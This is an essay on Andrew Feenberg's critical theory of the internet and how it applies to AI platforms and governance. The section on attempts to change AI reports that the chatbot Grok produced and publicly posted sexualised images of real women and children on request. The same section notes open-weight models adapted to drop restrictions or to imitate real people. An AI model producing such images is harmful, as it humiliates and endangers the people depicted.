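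The title comes from Marcuse. In the 1960s he called for a "Great Refusal", a complete rejection of a society rich enough to absorb almost any demand. In the 1970s, after the New Left broke up, he adopted a German slogan about a "long march through the institutions", which meant joining them and bringing the conflict inside. Feenberg thinks critics who write off the internet are repeating the refusal and overlooking struggles already going on. He accepts that the long march will usually have ambiguous results.

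Feenberg is right that a small number of visible campaigns does not prove that online groups are unimportant. But his iceberg argument depends on how much activity is less visible, and Bakardjieva's chapter, the only one that might have given an estimate, does not include a count. Feenberg says only that political economy is useful as a partial account and tempts some people to over-generalise, and he does not discuss Dean. His reply does not answer Fuchs's objection, which applies however numerous and active the groups are.

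### Who dominated the internet in 2012

In the 2012 introduction, Feenberg wrote that the internet was "dominated not by business but by users". He conceded that companies were buying up community sites and filling them with advertisements, but said this did not necessarily disturb what people said there. In the 2014 chapter, he compared such a site to a common carrier, a business like the telephone company that carries everyone's messages without choosing among them.

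He was right that users did the writing, since people went to Facebook largely to read each other's posts. But Facebook was not a common carrier like a telephone company, which puts through every call, because by 2012 it was selecting and ranking the posts that each user saw. For one week that January, two months before the book appeared, the company's researchers held back some cheerful or gloomy posts from the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether the tone of their own posts would change. Adam Kramer and colleagues reported in 2014 that it did, very slightly. The users had not known that anyone was adjusting what they read.

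Feenberg had reasons of his own to be more cautious. His idea of a technical code directs attention to whoever sets the design, and on Facebook that was the company. The surveillance chapter, which he co-wrote, points out that Facebook owned its users' profile information and aimed advertising at them very precisely. In the 2014 chapter, Feenberg drops the information model and lists five features of the internet, most of which both of the remaining models use:

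| Feature of the internet | Use in the consumption model | Use in the community model |
|---|---|---|
| No central control | Marketing | Open communication |
| Anonymity | None listed | Free expression, including dissent |
| Broadcasting | Delivering content | Mobilising people |
| Data storage | Data mining | Keeping a group's history |
| Online community | A source of data | Community life |

The claim in the last row comes close to a concession to Fuchs. Feenberg's main fear was that online television would crowd communities out, but a company that makes its money from their data would rather own them. The two models can then describe the same website, where members publish for one another and the owner sets the terms. Network neutrality doesn't help there, because it binds the company that carries the signal, not the one that runs the site. Feenberg even grants that advertising and lax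 privacy rules give Facebook a "consumerist bias", which is hard to reconcile with his comparison to the telephone company.

Feenberg's language was harsher by the 2017 article, in which he called the online activities of business and government "parasitic". He still maintained that they did not cancel out the value of free communication.

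## Platforms and AI: Feenberg's revised account and its uses since 2019

In 2012 Feenberg wrote that users dominated the internet. He revised this account in *The Information Society* in 2019, writing that Facebook and Google ran the dominant systems, though others still contested them. He continued to think that the internet had not reached closure, but he changed his list of its possible futures.

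Feenberg's revised account drops the information model, keeps the consumption and community models, and adds a cyber-political model, in which states and their agents secretly use the internet to spread propaganda and disrupt opponents. This differs from ordinary online politics because it is carried out by computer professionals who hide whom they work for. They use false accounts, automated accounts (bots) and malicious software, and need little from the network except that it be unregulated. Feenberg thinks they threaten both other models, because people stop trusting a discussion once they suspect that some of its members are impostors.

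### From projects to profiles

Feenberg begins his explanation with a change in how online groups formed. Going online was once difficult and expensive, so people needed a good reason to do it, and most early groups formed around a project such as a class, a business meeting or a hobby. Many people also had a homepage, which visitors could read but not reply to. Social networking sites combined groups and homepages by giving each member a page that friends could reply to, and groups now formed around a person instead of a project.

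Feenberg thinks online groups did less good after that. His explanation comes from the philosophers Yuk Hui and Harry Halpin, who argue that these sites treat people as finished profiles and friendships as links between them. People who work on something together change each other, but profiles mostly encourage them to show off.

The network effect then concentrated users on a few sites. A site for talking to people becomes more useful as more people join, so Facebook's users attracted more users. The company could record what they did, predict what they might buy, and sell advertisers access to them. The internet's basic protocols still treated all computers alike, but a few sites now received most of the connections. Feenberg describes the result as a personalised kind of broadcasting, in which thousands of people who search for snow tyres get the same advertisements.

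Political actors then began using the advertisers' tools. Data used to find likely buyers of snow tyres could also be used to find resentful voters. Television viewers know who broadcast propaganda and can hold the broadcaster responsible, but a Russian troll online can pass for a neighbour.

This last step is the least well supported. Feenberg writes of "catastrophic effects" and says that Donald Trump's election put cyber-politics to the test, but he offers no measurements. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared American Twitter users' survey answers with the Russian posts that had reached them during the 2016 campaign. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They studied only one site and one campaign, so the damage to trust that worries Feenberg may still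 be real.

The move from projects to profiles is also incomplete. When Feenberg searched for ALS forums, he found dozens, compared with only a few in 1995. He also mentions patients who run a Facebook page about their illness, so a site built around profiles can host a group with a project.

In the article, Feenberg answers Fuchs better than he did in his earlier work. He still holds that Facebook's profits do not cancel the value of what people say there, but he now compares the company and its users to two species that live off each other, since the users need a meeting place and the company needs their data. But the comparison makes it easy to forget that only the company can redesign the meeting place. Feenberg even repeats his claim that the network works much like a common carrier.

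Feenberg is gloomier in *Critical Constructivism*, which the philosopher Darryl Cressman included in a 2022 collection on Feenberg's work. Feenberg says there that the internet "once enhanced public debate" but that a few large corporations now control it. He lists the resulting threat to liberty alongside climate change as one of the great crises of the time.

### What happened to his remedies

Feenberg ends the 2019 article with proposals that he admits may look utopian, though he says all of them have precedents:

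- Political advertisements online should name their source, as they do on television, and social networks should find and exclude bots and trolls.
- The law should stop companies from freely collecting and selling personal data. Social networks would live on subscriptions or public money instead.
- Security agencies should spy only where there is an actual threat.
- Governments should break up the internet monopolies.
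- People who take part in services such as Uber and Airbnb should choose the managers, and governments should help free these services from venture capital.
- Governments should pay for a decentralised social network, since venture capitalists probably won't.

His precedent for breaking up Facebook is AT&T, the telephone monopoly that the US government split in 1984 without interrupting anyone's calls. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, sought a similar breakup in December 2020, when it sued to make Facebook (now Meta) give up Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not shown Meta to be a monopolist, because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users. Friends' posts took up only 17 per cent of the time people spent on Facebook and 7 per cent of the time they spent on Instagram. The agency appealed in January 2026.

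Those figures support Feenberg's diagnosis but weaken the case for his remedy. Facebook had become the personalised broadcaster he described, and the court therefore saw it as one broadcaster among several. The AT&T breakup is also an imperfect precedent, because customers of the new telephone companies could still call each other. If a government split Facebook without requiring the new companies to let their users message each other, the network effect would probably draw everyone back to one of them.

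On Mastodon, a decentralised network, thousands of independently run servers exchange posts, so a user who dislikes one server's rules can move to another and keep their followers. Mastodon had about 2.5 million monthly users soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, then lost more than half of them. Bluesky, which began as a project at Twitter, had some 40 million accounts by late 2025. Venture capitalists helped to fund it, contrary to Feenberg's prediction, though most of its users still depend on servers that the company runs. Public money has played a smaller part, for example through European Union grants to the video network PeerTube. Decentralised networks work, but Meta, which already had Instagram's users, still outgrew them with Threads. It started Threads in 2023, let people join with their Instagram accounts, and reported 400 million monthly users two years later.

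Feenberg still feared the end of network neutrality, which he now thought could change the internet beyond recognition. The Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, had adopted strong neutrality rules in 2015 and voted to repeal them in 2017. It restored them in April 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that the agency lacked the authority to impose them. California and several other states have their own rules.

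Even so, home internet in the United States has not split into fast lanes for those who pay and a slow lane for everyone else. State laws may be part of the reason. So far the larger changes to online groups have come from the companies that own the sites, which net neutrality rules do not cover.

### What Feenberg has said about AI

Feenberg has said little about AI. In a short interview, *Philosophy of technology* (Feenberg and Carvalho, 2015), he calls the hype its main danger and complains that the Pentagon and others have spent billions on the "hopeless project" of a machine that thinks like a human. That judgement has aged badly, since today's models, whether or not they think like humans, write software and prove new theorems, and more than a billion people use them.

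Feenberg's interview on automation in *Questioning Algorithms* (2022) is more useful, although it does not discuss chatbots. He compares automatic operation to the gear, which engineers can build into many kinds of machine. The social results differ depending on who influences the design. Managers who control work from above use automation to reduce the skill a job needs, which makes workers cheap and easy to replace. Feenberg regards this deskilling as a technical code, and thinks computers have spread it from the factory to education and government. If workers and the surrounding community controlled automation from below, they would design it differently, but many more people would need technical knowledge.

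Feenberg expects algorithms to organise society whichever way politics goes, and he warns that they can absorb attempts to change it. He is hopeful because protest has become common since the 1950s, when he was growing up in the United States and only a few intellectuals criticised the system.

You On AI Encyclopedia's *Andrew Feenberg* credits Feenberg with podcast appearances about AI and a keynote at a Gonzaga University conference. The podcast appearances are unconfirmed. A keynote at that conference in April 2025 did apply his philosophy to AI, but another scholar gave it. You On AI's book-length *Andrew Feenberg* is an AI-written simulation that he did not endorse.

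Other writers, rather than Feenberg himself, have applied his account to AI. Some writers have reached similar proposals through their own arguments. In *Can AI Become a Labor Commons?*, for instance, Vieta (2025) calls for "cooperativizing the code", which means building AI within frameworks that communities run. This is close to what Feenberg wanted for Uber and Airbnb.

### Three attempts to change AI

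Recent events offer a possible example of each type of democratic rationalization. The comparison is not Feenberg's, and he might reject parts of it.

Public controversy has had the clearest result. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs, and Grok posted the pictures publicly. After an outcry and several official investigations, X restricted the feature. The European Union then amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission, the ban began to apply in December 2026, so it is too early to know how well it works.

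Grok harmed the women in the photographs whether or not they used it. They resemble the people in Feenberg's 2019 article who live beside a polluted stream and become part of a factory's network without joining it. Such people organise after the damage has begun. Discussing public influence with McCarthy in a 2023 interview, Feenberg said he expected most interventions to come after the fact, because only then do people care enough to have an opinion. Correcting the technology only at that point allows serious harm, because it can spread a humiliating picture in seconds.

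OpenAI tried something closer to participatory design in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contested questions, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Their preferences mostly matched the document. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and rejected other suggestions.

In the 2015 interview, Feenberg's examples of "democratic interventions" include companies asking users to evaluate products, so OpenAI's exercise seems to qualify. By 2023, however, he thought that protests, lawsuits and boycotts mattered more than formal arrangements such as citizen juries. The exercise gives some support to that view. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on. The participants answered separately and, unlike the AIDS patients, never became a group that could object.

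Creative appropriation requires something that users can alter. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, and within about a week developers had posted more than 500 adapted versions. Some people compressed the model to run on cheaper machines. The American search company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions about Chinese politics that the original avoided.

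The match with the Minitel is loose, because much of the work on R1 gave the model no new purpose and only made it do the same job more cheaply or with fewer restrictions. Those who did it were also mostly programmers and companies, not lay people.

Still, nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. OpenAI's GPT-4o was a closed model, and some users treated it as a companion. When the company replaced it in August 2025, these users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and those users had no copy to run themselves.

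Open weights also make the nudification ban harder to enforce. In 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding nearly 35,000 downloadable versions of image models that users had adapted to imitate particular individuals, almost all of them women. These users were also changing a technology for their own purposes. Their changes are not democratic by Feenberg's standard, because he requires a challenge to uncover a real problem, but publishers of open weights cannot apply that test to everyone who downloads them.

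### Can the public still reach the design?

AI may be harder for the public to influence than the early internet was. Neff (2025) argues in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* that AI inherently tends towards centralisation and control. On the early internet, someone with a connected computer and some skill could start a new service. Training a leading AI model takes so many chips and so much money that few organisations can do it. Most people can reach the model only through its owner's website or app.

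Feenberg would probably dispute the word "inherent", since he thinks automation can serve either kind of control. The Minitel also complicates the contrast, because its users changed what a centralised network was for. They succeeded partly because chat was profitable, and AI companies have the same reason to adopt uses their customers invent. People who want something unprofitable, such as less data collection, need another form of pressure.

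Regulation can supply it, as the European ban did. Open weights help too, but people who can afford to adapt a model usually don't have the money to train its successor, so they depend on companies that may decide not to release the next one. The best open-weight models are already some months behind the best closed ones.

Himmelreich (2022) raises a different objection, that wider participation is the wrong goal. *Against "Democratizing AI"* gives five arguments against involving more people in more decisions about AI, including that this would duplicate existing forms of governance and take a lot of resources. Himmelreich would rather make existing governing bodies more democratic. By that standard, the European ban is a better model than OpenAI's survey. Feenberg could accept that ranking, but he would add that public bodies often need outside pressure, as they did over Grok.
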